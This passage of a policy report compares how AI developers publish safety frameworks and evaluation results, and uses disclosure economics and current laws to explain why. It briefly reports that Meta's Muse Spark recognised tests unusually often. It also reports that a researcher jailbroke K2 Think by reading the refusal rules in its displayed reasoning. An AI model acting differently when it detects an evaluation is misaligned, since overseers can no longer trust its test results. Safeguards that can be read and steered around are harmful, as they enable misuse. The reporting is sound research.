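Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, followed in February 2025. Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and to stop developing one that would make such an attack possible when nothing else did. Two months later it released Llama 4 and published little about its safety testing beyond a statement that experts had checked it. This was less than Meta had published about its last major model before the framework. Later that year it declined to sign the EU's code of practice.

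When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it did not release the weights, and it said more about safety than before. It had revised its framework, and its announcement summarised results on weapons, hacking and loss of control, with details to come in a separate report. Apollo Research also tested the model shortly before launch and found that it recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The finding was awkward for Meta to announce because it casts some doubt on the good results, but Meta decided it was no reason to withhold the model.

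### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all published frameworks in 2025, but only Amazon followed with a full set of results on the dangers listed in its framework. In July 2025, about ten weeks after customers got access to Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, the company published a paper on it that covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. Amazon combined benchmarks with attacks by experts and studies of how much the model helped people, and outside specialists did part of the work. It concluded that Nova Premier stayed below the thresholds at which the framework would have blocked a release.

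Microsoft's framework covers similar dangers. The company's published results for Phi-3, a family of small models from April 2024, concern harmful answers, and a separate team inside Microsoft did the adversarial testing. Small models are unlikely to come near the framework's limits, so the Phi-3 results are a poor guide to what Microsoft would publish about a model close to the frontier.

Nvidia published safety results for Nemotron-4 340B when it released the model's weights in June 2024. It measured how often the model gave unsafe answers and ran an automated scan for common weaknesses. These tests are useful to companies that want to build products on the model, which is mainly what Nvidia hopes its customers will do. They don't show how much the model could help an attacker.

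### Mistral, Cohere, Naver and G42

Mistral, the best-known European developer, published no safety framework by the February 2025 deadline it had accepted in Seoul. It has also published few safety results. The Mistral 7B paper, which came out about two weeks after the model in 2023, reports that the model declined every one of 175 unsafe prompts when it ran with Mistral's recommended instructions, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

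Outsiders have published some of the missing evaluations. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that Mistral's Pixtral models were about 60 times as likely as leading closed models to produce text on the sexual exploitation of children. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it had an interest in finding them, but Mistral had published no comparable results to check the claim against.

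The Canadian company Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its February 2025 framework concentrates on the harms those customers are likely to encounter. Cohere published its technical report on the Command A model less than three weeks after the model's launch. The report gives results for how well the model avoids unsafe content in two settings, one stricter than the other, but not for whether it would help with weapons.

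Naver, in South Korea, published its safety framework in June 2024, only a month after the Seoul summit. It promised to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their ability grew sixfold, a promise that didn't commit it to publishing results as often. Naver had published its main safety results for HyperCLOVA X that April, more than seven months after launching the model. They dealt largely with bias and toxic language.

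G42, in the United Arab Emirates, published a framework in February 2025 that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks. That September it released K2 Think with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and the accompanying paper included scores for refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. Within hours of the release, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI got around the safeguards. K2 Think displayed its reasoning, including the rules it was applying when it refused, and he used those rules to adjust his next attempt.

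### Nine developers compared

The table gives one early or important set of results for each developer, not always its first. The last column covers only the testing behind those results.

| Developer | Country | First framework | Results for a named model | At launch? | Outside testers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | US | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Grok 4, August 2025: refusals, honesty, hacking, biology | No, 42 days later | For hacking, unnamed |
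| Meta | US | February 2025 | Llama 3.1, July 2024: hacking, chemical and biological attacks | Yes | Experts took part |
| Amazon | US | February 2025 | Nova Premier, July 2025: weapons, hacking, AI research | No, about ten weeks later | For part of the work |
| Microsoft | US | February 2025 | Phi-3, April 2024: harmful answers | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | US | 2025 | Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024: unsafe answers, common weaknesses | Yes | No |
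| Mistral | France | None by the February 2025 deadline | Mistral 7B, October 2023: refusals | No, about two weeks later | No |
| Cohere | Canada | February 2025 | Command A, spring 2025: unsafe content | No, under three weeks later | No |
| Naver | South Korea | June 2024 | HyperCLOVA X, April 2024: bias, toxic language | No, over seven months later | No |
| G42 | UAE | February 2025 | K2 Think, September 2025: refusals, jailbreaks | Yes | No |

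Eight of the nine developers have a framework, and most of these frameworks are about catastrophic misuse. Only three of the nine sets of results measure how much the model could contribute to such misuse. One likely reason is that the Seoul pledge set a deadline for frameworks but not for test results. A framework is also easier to publish, since it can stay in use for years and contains no test scores that could reflect badly on the developer.

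The table contains developers' better examples, so it isn't comparable with the 3.6% that SemiAnalysis found by counting every Chinese release. A full count would make most of these companies look worse, Mistral probably more than Amazon. Even among these favourable examples, five of the nine sets of results came out after launch. Three of the nine measured dangerous abilities, and two of those, from xAI and Amazon, came out at least six weeks after customers began using the models.

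## When publishing is informative, and why most stay silent

Most of the results that followers have published could have come from a developer that takes safety seriously or from one that only wants to appear to. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, usually with job applicants or sellers rather than AI companies. Their models help explain when outsiders can learn something from a developer's decision to publish, and why so many developers prefer to stay silent.

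### Acts that cost the careless more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why employers might pay educated workers more even if school taught nothing useful. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. But if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can be evidence of ability, because a less able person wouldn't have found it worth the effort.

Autor's *Lecture Note 20*, written for an economics course at MIT, gives a numerical example of the model. Able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1. A year of school costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1, counting effort as well as money. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of school, and 1 to everyone else. An able worker goes to school because it raises pay by 1 and costs 0.75. A less able worker doesn't go, because the same raise would cost 1.5. Employers then find that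 their educated workers do produce 2, so they have no reason to change what they pay. Economists call this separating, because the two types act differently and employers can tell them apart.

If employers asked for only a quarter of a year of school, both types would go, which economists call pooling. Employers would learn nothing from the schooling and would pay everyone the average, 1.5 if the types are equally common.

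Let B be what an AI developer gains when outsiders believe it is careful, for example through extra sales or an easier time with regulators. Publication distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if it costs a careful developer at most B and a careless one at least B. The costs can differ because a careful developer has already run the tests and fixed much of what it found, so it mainly has to write up the results. A careless one has to start testing, perhaps delay its launch, and then either fix the problems or publish embarrassing scores.

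Suppose half of all developers are careful and B is $10 million. Publishing the results of a demanding test costs a careful developer $4 million and a careless one $15 million. The careful developer gains $6 million by publishing. The careless one would lose $5 million, so it stays silent, and outsiders correctly conclude that it is careless.

Now suppose developers choose their own tests, and an easy multiple-choice test costs either type $1 million. If outsiders can't tell an easy test from a demanding one, they give each publisher an even chance of being careful, which is worth $5 million to the publisher. The careless developer now publishes and gains $4 million. The careful developer switches to the easy test too, because it would gain only $1 million with the demanding one. Both types publish, so outsiders can't use publication to tell which developers are careful.

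The outcome also depends on the readers. If outsiders can recognise a demanding test, the careful developer can go back to it and earn its $6 million, and the careless one can't afford to do the same. SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test in several of Zhipu's papers, is therefore weak evidence of care to readers who know what it measures, though it may impress others.

### How far to change one's mind

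In practice, some careful developers stay silent and some careless ones publish. How much publication should change our opinion of a developer depends on how much more often careful developers publish than careless ones. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

Suppose 50 of 100 developers are careful, so an outsider starts out 50% confident that any one of them is careful. If careful developers publish some kind of safety result with probability 0.8 and careless ones with probability 0.6, then 40 careful and 30 careless developers publish. A developer that publishes therefore has a 40 in 70 chance of being careful, or 57%, only slightly more than the initial 50%.

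Suppose instead that a developer does something like publishing in detail a bad result that it could easily have left out. If careful developers do this with probability 0.4 and careless ones with probability 0.05, then on average 20 of the 50 careful developers and 2.5 of the 50 careless ones will do it, and the belief that the developer is careful rises to 89%. A sceptic who began at 20% would end at 67%, while ordinary publication would have moved that sceptic only to 25%.

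Most careful developers don't take the more informative step, so an outsider shouldn't treat its absence as strong evidence against a developer. In the example, a developer that doesn't take it still has a 39% chance of being careful.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, but the arithmetic suggests that readers can learn less from the existence of a model card than from anything in it that a careless developer would probably have left out. One possible example is xAI's correction in its Grok 4.1 card, which showed that its earlier refusal scores covered only English.

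### Why silence ought to look bad

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst of a seller that discloses nothing. They assumed that a seller knows the quality of its product, can prove it at no cost, and can hide the truth but not lie about it.

Smith's Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students who can choose whether to show an employer their grades. The grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 show theirs, the rest average 2.9, so employers will assume a 2.9 for anyone who stays silent. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by showing their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, so students above 2.45 want to show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only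 the student with the worst grade has nothing to gain from disclosing, and employers can infer that a silent student has that grade.

If AI developers behaved like these students, the safest would publish first, the next safest would follow to avoid looking worse than they are, and governments wouldn't need to require publication. But SemiAnalysis found published results for 3.6% of Chinese releases, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong for this market.

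### What a cost of publishing does

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Suppose each developer's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and its reputation is worth whatever outsiders believe that number to be. If publishing costs k, a developer publishes when its safety minus k is higher than the number outsiders assume for silent developers.

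Developers above some threshold T then publish, and those below it stay silent. The silent ones lie between 0 and T, so outsiders assume they are at the average, T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gets the same payoff whether or not it publishes, so T − k = T/2. This gives T = 2k, so only developers above 2k publish.

| Cost of publishing (k) | Share that publish | Average safety of the silent |
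|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | None are silent |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.48 | about 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 or more | None | 0.5 |

To get a rate of 3.6%, k would have to be about 0.48, meaning that publishing would cost nearly half the difference in value between the worst possible reputation and the best. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because real safety isn't a single number with all values equally likely, developers don't all face the same cost, and SemiAnalysis's rate is a share of releases while the model's is a share of developers.

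The last column of the table matters more than the exact value of k. When almost everyone is silent, the silent developers average 0.48, barely below the overall average of 0.5. In this model, an outsider would be wrong to conclude that a silent Chinese developer must be among the worst, because silence is a bad sign only once most developers publish.

Jovanovic also showed that if cost is the only reason for silence, a law that forces everyone to disclose makes society worse off, because sellers must pay for information that isn't worth the price. This conclusion doesn't apply well to dangerous AI models. Someone who never bought a model can still be the victim of a cyberattack carried out with it, and the developer doesn't consider that person's interest in the information when deciding what to publish.

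### Audiences that don't penalise silence

Unravelling also requires an audience that notices silence and draws the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then had to act. Players revealed good news and tended to withhold bad news. Many of the second players weren't suspicious enough of silence. The more the players with bad news expected this, the more they withheld, and on average their expectations were accurate.

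Receivers in the laboratory game were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback. People choosing an AI model are in a similar position, because they will rarely find out whether a silent developer had a dangerous result. But the game can't show how a government or a large corporate customer would behave, since these buyers have specialists to ask questions and may already understand what silence implies.

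*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a research review, finds the same trusting attitude in ordinary markets. Restaurants generally didn't display their hygiene reports until the law required it. Hospitals can keep quiet about poor ratings partly because patients still believe their own hospital is above average.

An audience can also react badly to the subject of a disclosure. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who all avoided disclosing the long-term harm of smoking even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. Telling smokers that one brand is less deadly reminds them that all brands are deadly. A developer with an unusually safe model could have the same problem if its customers had never thought about biological weapons before reading the model card.

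### Developers that may not have tested

An outsider often can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result. Dye showed in 1985 that this doubt alone is enough to stop unravelling. A developer that hasn't tested its model can't prove that it hasn't, and on average its model is no worse than anyone else's. Developers with bad results can therefore hide among those that haven't tested.

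Suppose again that safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that publishing is free, and that half of developers have run no tests. Solving Dye's equation, as Smith sets it out, shows that developers who have tested will publish if they score above 0.41, so only 29% of all developers publish. If 93% had run no tests, about 3.6% would publish.

We would expect the rate SemiAnalysis found if publishing were very burdensome, but also if it were no burden and hardly anyone tested. We can't tell which is true from the count alone. Chinese developers must run some content tests for regulators, so the claim that 93% of releases went untested can't be right for every kind of safety, though it may well be right for tests of whether models help with biological weapons.

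A rule that requires AI developers to publish their test results, but not to run the tests, could make matters worse. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that sellers may look for less information if they have to publish whatever they find. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. Similarly, an AI developer could avoid having to publish dangerous-capability results by not testing for dangerous capabilities.

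### Secrecy and legal exposure

Some of what developers lose by publishing is commercial. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye calls information proprietary if disclosing it reduces a company's expected future earnings. A detailed account of a hacking test could be proprietary in this sense, since it may show rivals how the developer got good results from the model.

Smith explains that the effect depends on what the news means for competitors. If a developer shows that its own model resists hijacking unusually well, the result is bad news for its rivals, so the developer should be glad to publish. If it shows that a cheap new method makes any model resist hijacking, rivals can copy the method, so the developer has reason to keep quiet, even though the public would probably benefit more from this second result.

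Smith also describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a company may reveal only middling results, because another party, such as a regulator, may act against it if its news is too good. An AI developer could face this problem with a high score for finding software flaws, which might win customers but also prompt a government to restrict the AI model. Wagenhofer's model would predict that developers disclose enough ability to look competitive but not enough to look dangerous. MiniMax's dramatic account of what M4 could do doesn't fit that prediction, unless the company expected the account to impress the Chinese government more than it alarmed it.

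Legal risk can also discourage publication. A published test that finds a danger is a dated record that the developer knew about it when it released the model, and anyone harmed later could use that record in court. But Smith notes that managers sometimes release bad news because they fear being sued for withholding it. Which risk is greater depends on whether courts are harder on companies for going ahead despite a known danger or for concealing one.

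Publishing once also creates expectations. Dranove and Jin mention sellers who withhold a good rating because disclosing it would mean having to disclose a worse one later. When xAI stopped including hijacking results in its model cards after a bad score, outsiders could notice the gap only because it had published earlier scores.

Some of these drawbacks can be reduced. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much outside assessors should make public after reviewing a developer. One option is for the assessors to publish a full report and control its text, while giving the developer a limited time to correct errors and request the removal of sensitive passages. Another is to disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. Developers might agree to that more readily, but readers wouldn't learn how thorough the assessors were or what they found, and a developer could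 ignore a serious problem without facing public pressure.

### Official caution in China

Chinese developers may have a further reason for silence. Long before DeepSeek published its risk policy, the South China Morning Post reported that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, meaning the most serious dangers from advanced models. Chang and Hsiao summarise the report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, DeepSeek didn't respond to requests for comment, and nobody outside the company seems to know what the evaluation covered. If the report is right, DeepSeek had tested for these risks, and its silence in that period was at least partly a decision not to publish.

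Chang and Hsiao also cite Sarah Sun, who runs AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore. She says that American developers publish risk reports partly to raise money, while in China regulators and investors are harder to win over if a model has a reputation for being risky. In the signalling model, the same publication would add to B in the United States and to the cost in China. Sun's account is plausible, but it is one expert's opinion, and it doesn't explain why Zhipu and DeepSeek went on to publish more.

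Government-linked testers in China have been cautious too. In July 2025 CAICT, the state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated two of the models high-risk, nine medium and three low, and called the remaining one's risk controllable. CAICT doesn't name the model in most of the results it reports. In another case it wrote only that "a domestic reasoning large model" had produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to trick it.

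Anonymous results still show regulators how common a problem is, and CAICT can presumably tell each company privately what it found. But a customer who knows only that two of the 15 models are high-risk can't tell which ones to avoid, and the developer of the safest model gets no more credit than the others. Companies therefore lose much of the reward for doing well. Anonymity also spares them embarrassment if they do badly, which may be why they agree to take part.

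CAICT sometimes names the models it tests. For example, it reported that in a joint test with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive subjects.

### What is different for followers

A follower can publish more cheaply than a leader could a few years ago. Leaders and academics have already built many of the tests, and a follower can copy the layout of a leader's model card and reuse its scores for comparison. The lower cost should lead to more publishing, but it also makes publishing less informative, because careless followers save money too. If the cost to a careless developer falls below B, both types will publish, and publishing won't distinguish them.

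Followers also get reassuring results on dangerous capabilities more easily, because their models are less capable. Moonshot could truthfully have published that Kimi K3 failed to take full control of a browser in the government tests. That would have reflected how capable the model was rather than how careful Moonshot had been, but it would have sounded like good news about safety. DeepSeek's comparison tiers make the same advantage part of a policy.

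Being behind doesn't help a developer much on tests of safeguards, because how well a model refuses dangerous requests depends a good deal on how hard its developer has worked on it. GLM-5.2's failure to refuse CAISI's attack-building tasks is therefore more useful for judging Z.ai's care than a low hacking score would have been. Refusals, resistance to tricks and the developer's response to bad results deserve more weight in judging a follower's care than a statement that its model stayed below a danger threshold.

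Dranove and Jin describe a model by Guo and Zhao (2008) in which the order of disclosure matters in a market with two sellers. The seller that discloses first reveals less than it would if both had to decide at the same time. The second seller may reveal more or less, depending on the cost of disclosure. So even in a simple model, a leader's decision to publish doesn't guarantee that a follower will too.

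### Four kinds of costly signal

Developers can earn credibility in several ways, some harder to fake than others. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI. The scheme comes from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), which studied how states convince each other that they mean what they say. Quek sorted signals by when the sender bears the cost and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

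| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example from *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

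A single act can combine several of these. When a developer publishes a model card, the money it spent on testing is a sunk cost. If it also promises a card for every future model, it ties its hands, because critics can point out any missing card. Keeping a testing team to fulfil that promise is an instalment cost.

Quek ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. For tied hands, sunk costs and instalments, only high-cost signals were more credible than signals that cost nothing, but for reducible costs, even a low-cost signal made the sender more credible. People may judge companies differently from states. If the result carries over, though, a short model card based on free public benchmarks should add little to a developer's credibility with a careful audience.

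Sunk costs can also fail as a signal because untrustworthy actors may be just as willing to accept them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that accepting a large cost up front wouldn't work, because an aggressive country would gain at least as much from being trusted as a peaceful one and would accept the cost too. Spreading the cost over instalments would fail for the same reason.

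In the earlier example with developers, both types gained $10 million from being believed. Suppose a careless developer gains $20 million instead, perhaps because it can win the same contracts while spending less on safety. A cost of $15 million no longer deters it, so publishing stops separating the types. A tied-hands signal could still work, since the developer pays when it breaks its promise. But somebody has to notice the breach and impose a penalty larger than the developer's gain from it.

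Patell and Guest also raise the problem that the sender can change. They mean governments, but companies change leaders and owners too. SpaceX bought xAI about six months after xAI published its first final framework, so outsiders had to reassess how much to trust the promises in it.

At least one signal is not available to followers. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe how Anthropic delayed releasing its Claude model until another company had released something similarly capable, giving up business to avoid speeding up a race. A follower's model by definition arrives after a comparable one, so waiting for a rival to go first would not show that the follower had made a sacrifice. A follower can still give up something of value by holding back a model's weights or delaying a launch to finish testing.

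### What the five explanations predict

Each of the five explanations for why a follower publishes implies a different kind of document. The reader a developer has in mind affects when it publishes, which language it uses, and what it includes.

| Explanation | Main audience | Timing | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regulation | Regulators and legislators | Near a legal deadline or while a rule is in draft | The regulator's, with terms from the law | The risks the law lists, and little else |
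| Market access | Corporate customers and investors | At a product launch, or before a large contract or share sale | The customers' | Reliability, data protection, certificates and comparisons with rivals |
| International legitimacy | Foreign governments and international bodies | Around summits, or after criticism from abroad | English, or English as well as the home language | Shared terms, red lines and work with respected outside groups |
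| Recruitment | Researchers | Regularly, often with technical papers | Usually English | New methods, code and named authors |
| Real concern | Anyone who could reduce the danger | Before release, or as soon as a problem appears | Whatever those people read | Bad results, what the developer changed, and warnings others can use |

Some of these clues work only for certain developers. Publishing in English suggests that a Chinese company wants foreign readers, but an American company would write in English anyway. Timing can also mislead, because a launch may fall near a legal deadline by chance, and a developer needs time to finish its tests whatever its motives.

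The clues also overlap. Suppose a card is written in English, compares the model with its rivals and appears on launch day, and each feature is twice as likely if the developer wants customers as if it wants recruits. If the features were independent, they would multiply the odds that it wants customers rather than recruits by eight. But a company writing for foreign customers will tend to do all three, so the real increase is smaller. A developer can also have several motives at once, and the same card may go to a regulator, a bank and a job applicant.

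Publication reveals most about a developer's motives when those motives conflict. Publishing a bad result when no law requires it and no customer has asked will probably cost the developer money, so market access is unlikely to be the reason. Expected regulation can't easily explain why a developer keeps publishing after a government drops a proposed rule. Real concern about safety is the hardest motive to test from public documents, because a worried developer might withhold the details of a biological test to keep them from attackers, or warn other companies in private. Outsiders would have to look for evidence of it in changes to the model or the launch that the developer would have preferred to avoid.

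## Law in force and law expected

A law can lead a developer to publish safety results in three ways. The developer may publish because the law requires it. It may publish early to prepare for a law that is pending, or in force but not yet enforced. Or it may publish voluntarily in the hope that legislators will see less need for a stricter law. Developers that are complying should publish at the deadline, in the documents the law names, while those that are preparing should publish some weeks or months earlier. Publishing to prevent a law makes sense only while legislators are undecided, so it should become less common once they have passed the law or dropped it.

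### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training material. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

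The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used 37 billion parameters to process each one. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. But Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown frontier abilities were possible with less computing power, and that the EU's AI Office could also designate models based on their capabilities. Since then, DeepSeek has had reason to expect that the stricter duties might apply to it even if its models stay below the threshold.

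These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the act didn't require the company to produce anything about that model when it published its first model card that August.

The European Commission's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer gives the AI Office a full report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report includes all relevant test results, how the developer ran the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Developers publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out commercial secrets and anything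 that would weaken their safeguards.

Under the code, developers don't have to publish even the summary if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. A follower usually can't claim this exemption by pointing to a leader's stronger model, because it has to know that model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and few followers know that much about a rival's closed model. Still, a developer could in principle comply with the code without publishing any safety results.

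The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require changes and have a model withdrawn, though withdrawal has little effect on weights people have already downloaded. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with private technical talks and use these powers if the talks aren't enough.

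The AI Office soon used the mildest of its enforcement powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 and notes extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty providers. Some questions, on copyright and transparency, were aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or hadn't published their training summaries.

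### Laws elsewhere

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish more than EU law does. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Other information, including reports of serious incidents, goes only to the state. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company.

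New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks and send the results to the science ministry, but they don't have to publish them. The government has put off fines for at least a year.

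China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The company must assess the service's security and register it with the authorities, and the tests mostly cover the model's output. No Chinese rule takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability in hacking or biology. The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, discusses such risks, but it is official guidance and creates no duty to publish test results.

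| Law or guidance | Start | What developers must publish | What goes only to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Summary of training material; safety summaries only where needed to deal with systemic risk | Full framework, full model report, serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework; a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents, quarterly summaries on internal use |
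| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | No safety test results | Results of risk assessment and reduction |
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023 | No safety test results | Security assessment and registration |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance only | Nothing | Nothing |

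California's law is the only one in force that clearly requires developers to publish the results of their assessments of a model's dangers, and it doesn't cover most developers behind the frontier. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the computing power set as the law's threshold, and Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the $500 million revenue threshold. Legal compliance can therefore explain why a few large American developers behind the frontier publish safety evaluations, but it explains very little of what Chinese developers have published.

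### xAI's two frameworks

xAI issued a new framework on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. The text is dated a day earlier. There is no need to guess the motive from the calendar, because xAI wrote that the framework complies with the California law and quoted its definition of catastrophic risk: roughly, an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

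The December framework also contained numerical limits that a reader could check. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied on fewer than half the questions in a test of honesty under pressure. Neither limit was very demanding. Grok 4's honesty score would have passed, and xAI didn't say whether the biology and chemistry limit covered questions that included a trick. Such questions had got past Grok 4.1's filter far more often than direct ones.

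xAI's next framework took effect on 30 June 2026, 33 days before EU enforcement began. If xAI revised its framework once a year on a random date, it would have about a 9% chance of landing that close before a given deadline. With several laws on the way, the chance of landing near one of them is higher, so the date alone is only moderate evidence.

The wording is much better evidence. In December xAI described two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. In June it listed the four in the EU code, which it credits in its footnotes: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The term "systemic risk" now appears throughout. xAI also lists the same eight ways to evaluate a model as the code, in the same order, from question sets to stand-in tests for classified material.

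The EU code explains the content of what xAI wrote in June, but xAI probably published it because of California's law. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days. The EU code would have required only a full copy for the AI Office and, where necessary, a public summary.

The June version was less informative to the public in one respect. Its explanation of how xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable refers to risk tiers and safety margins but omits the two numerical limits from December. xAI may have put the details in a version for the AI Office, since the code requires measurable tiers. If so, regulators learned more from the change.

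The law explains xAI's model cards less well than it explains the company's frameworks. xAI published its two punctual cards in autumn 2025, before SB 53 was in force, though it may have been preparing for the law. After the law took effect, xAI published the card for Grok 4.20 seven weeks after opening the public beta. xAI could argue that the beta falls under SB 53's exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but even so, it published this card later relative to release than the two earlier ones.

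### Where DeepSeek's wording comes from

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is harder to explain by law. No deadline fell that month, and DeepSeek had signed nothing that required it to publish a policy. But the policy came four months after EU enforcement began and just over three months after the AI Office sent its first requests. If DeepSeek received one, a published policy would have been useful to cite in its reply.

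DeepSeek's four risk areas are the same as the EU's, except that the EU code adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. This overlap is limited evidence that DeepSeek drew on the EU code, because the Chinese framework it cites for its red lines, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, deals with the same dangers. That framework came out in July 2025, the same month as the EU code. Both documents drew on years of international discussion about frontier risks, so a company could arrive at these four areas without reading the EU code.

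DeepSeek uses the term "systemic risk" as the EU code does, to cover all four areas. The first version of the Chinese framework uses it for only one category of risk, harm from the spread of AI through society as a whole, and puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in a separate category, misuse.

DeepSeek's approach resembles the EU code in two other ways. When judging how dangerous a model is, DeepSeek considers its capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) and context, the same four things the European Commission lists as sources of systemic risk. DeepSeek also published a short summary of a longer internal framework, which is the form the code expects for public release. The summary is weaker evidence of the code's influence than the shared list, because plenty of companies summarise internal documents for other reasons.

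DeepSeek's tiers depend on what rivals have released. The EU code expects tiers based on something measurable about the model or its risks, including at least one tier that none of the developer's models has reached. DeepSeek therefore probably did not design its system only to satisfy the AI Office.

DeepSeek most likely took its vocabulary and some of its structure from the EU code, took its red lines from the Chinese framework, and worked out the tiers itself. A company that wanted European regulators to recognise its policy might do this, but so might one that wanted to look up to date and borrowed from the most detailed text available. The wording shows which documents DeepSeek's staff had read, but not whether they were worried about a fine.

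Expected Chinese law may also explain DeepSeek's policy. Official guidance in China sometimes later becomes a binding standard, and a company that already has its own committee and tests would be well prepared if that happened. This explanation is hard to test for now because no proposed capability rule has a text or a date to compare with the policy.

### Who signed the EU codes

Not all followers signed the EU's code, which suggests that expected regulation is not their main reason to publish. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere as signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The company said that it "supports AI safety" but objected to other parts of the EU's rules, according to a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and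 security*.

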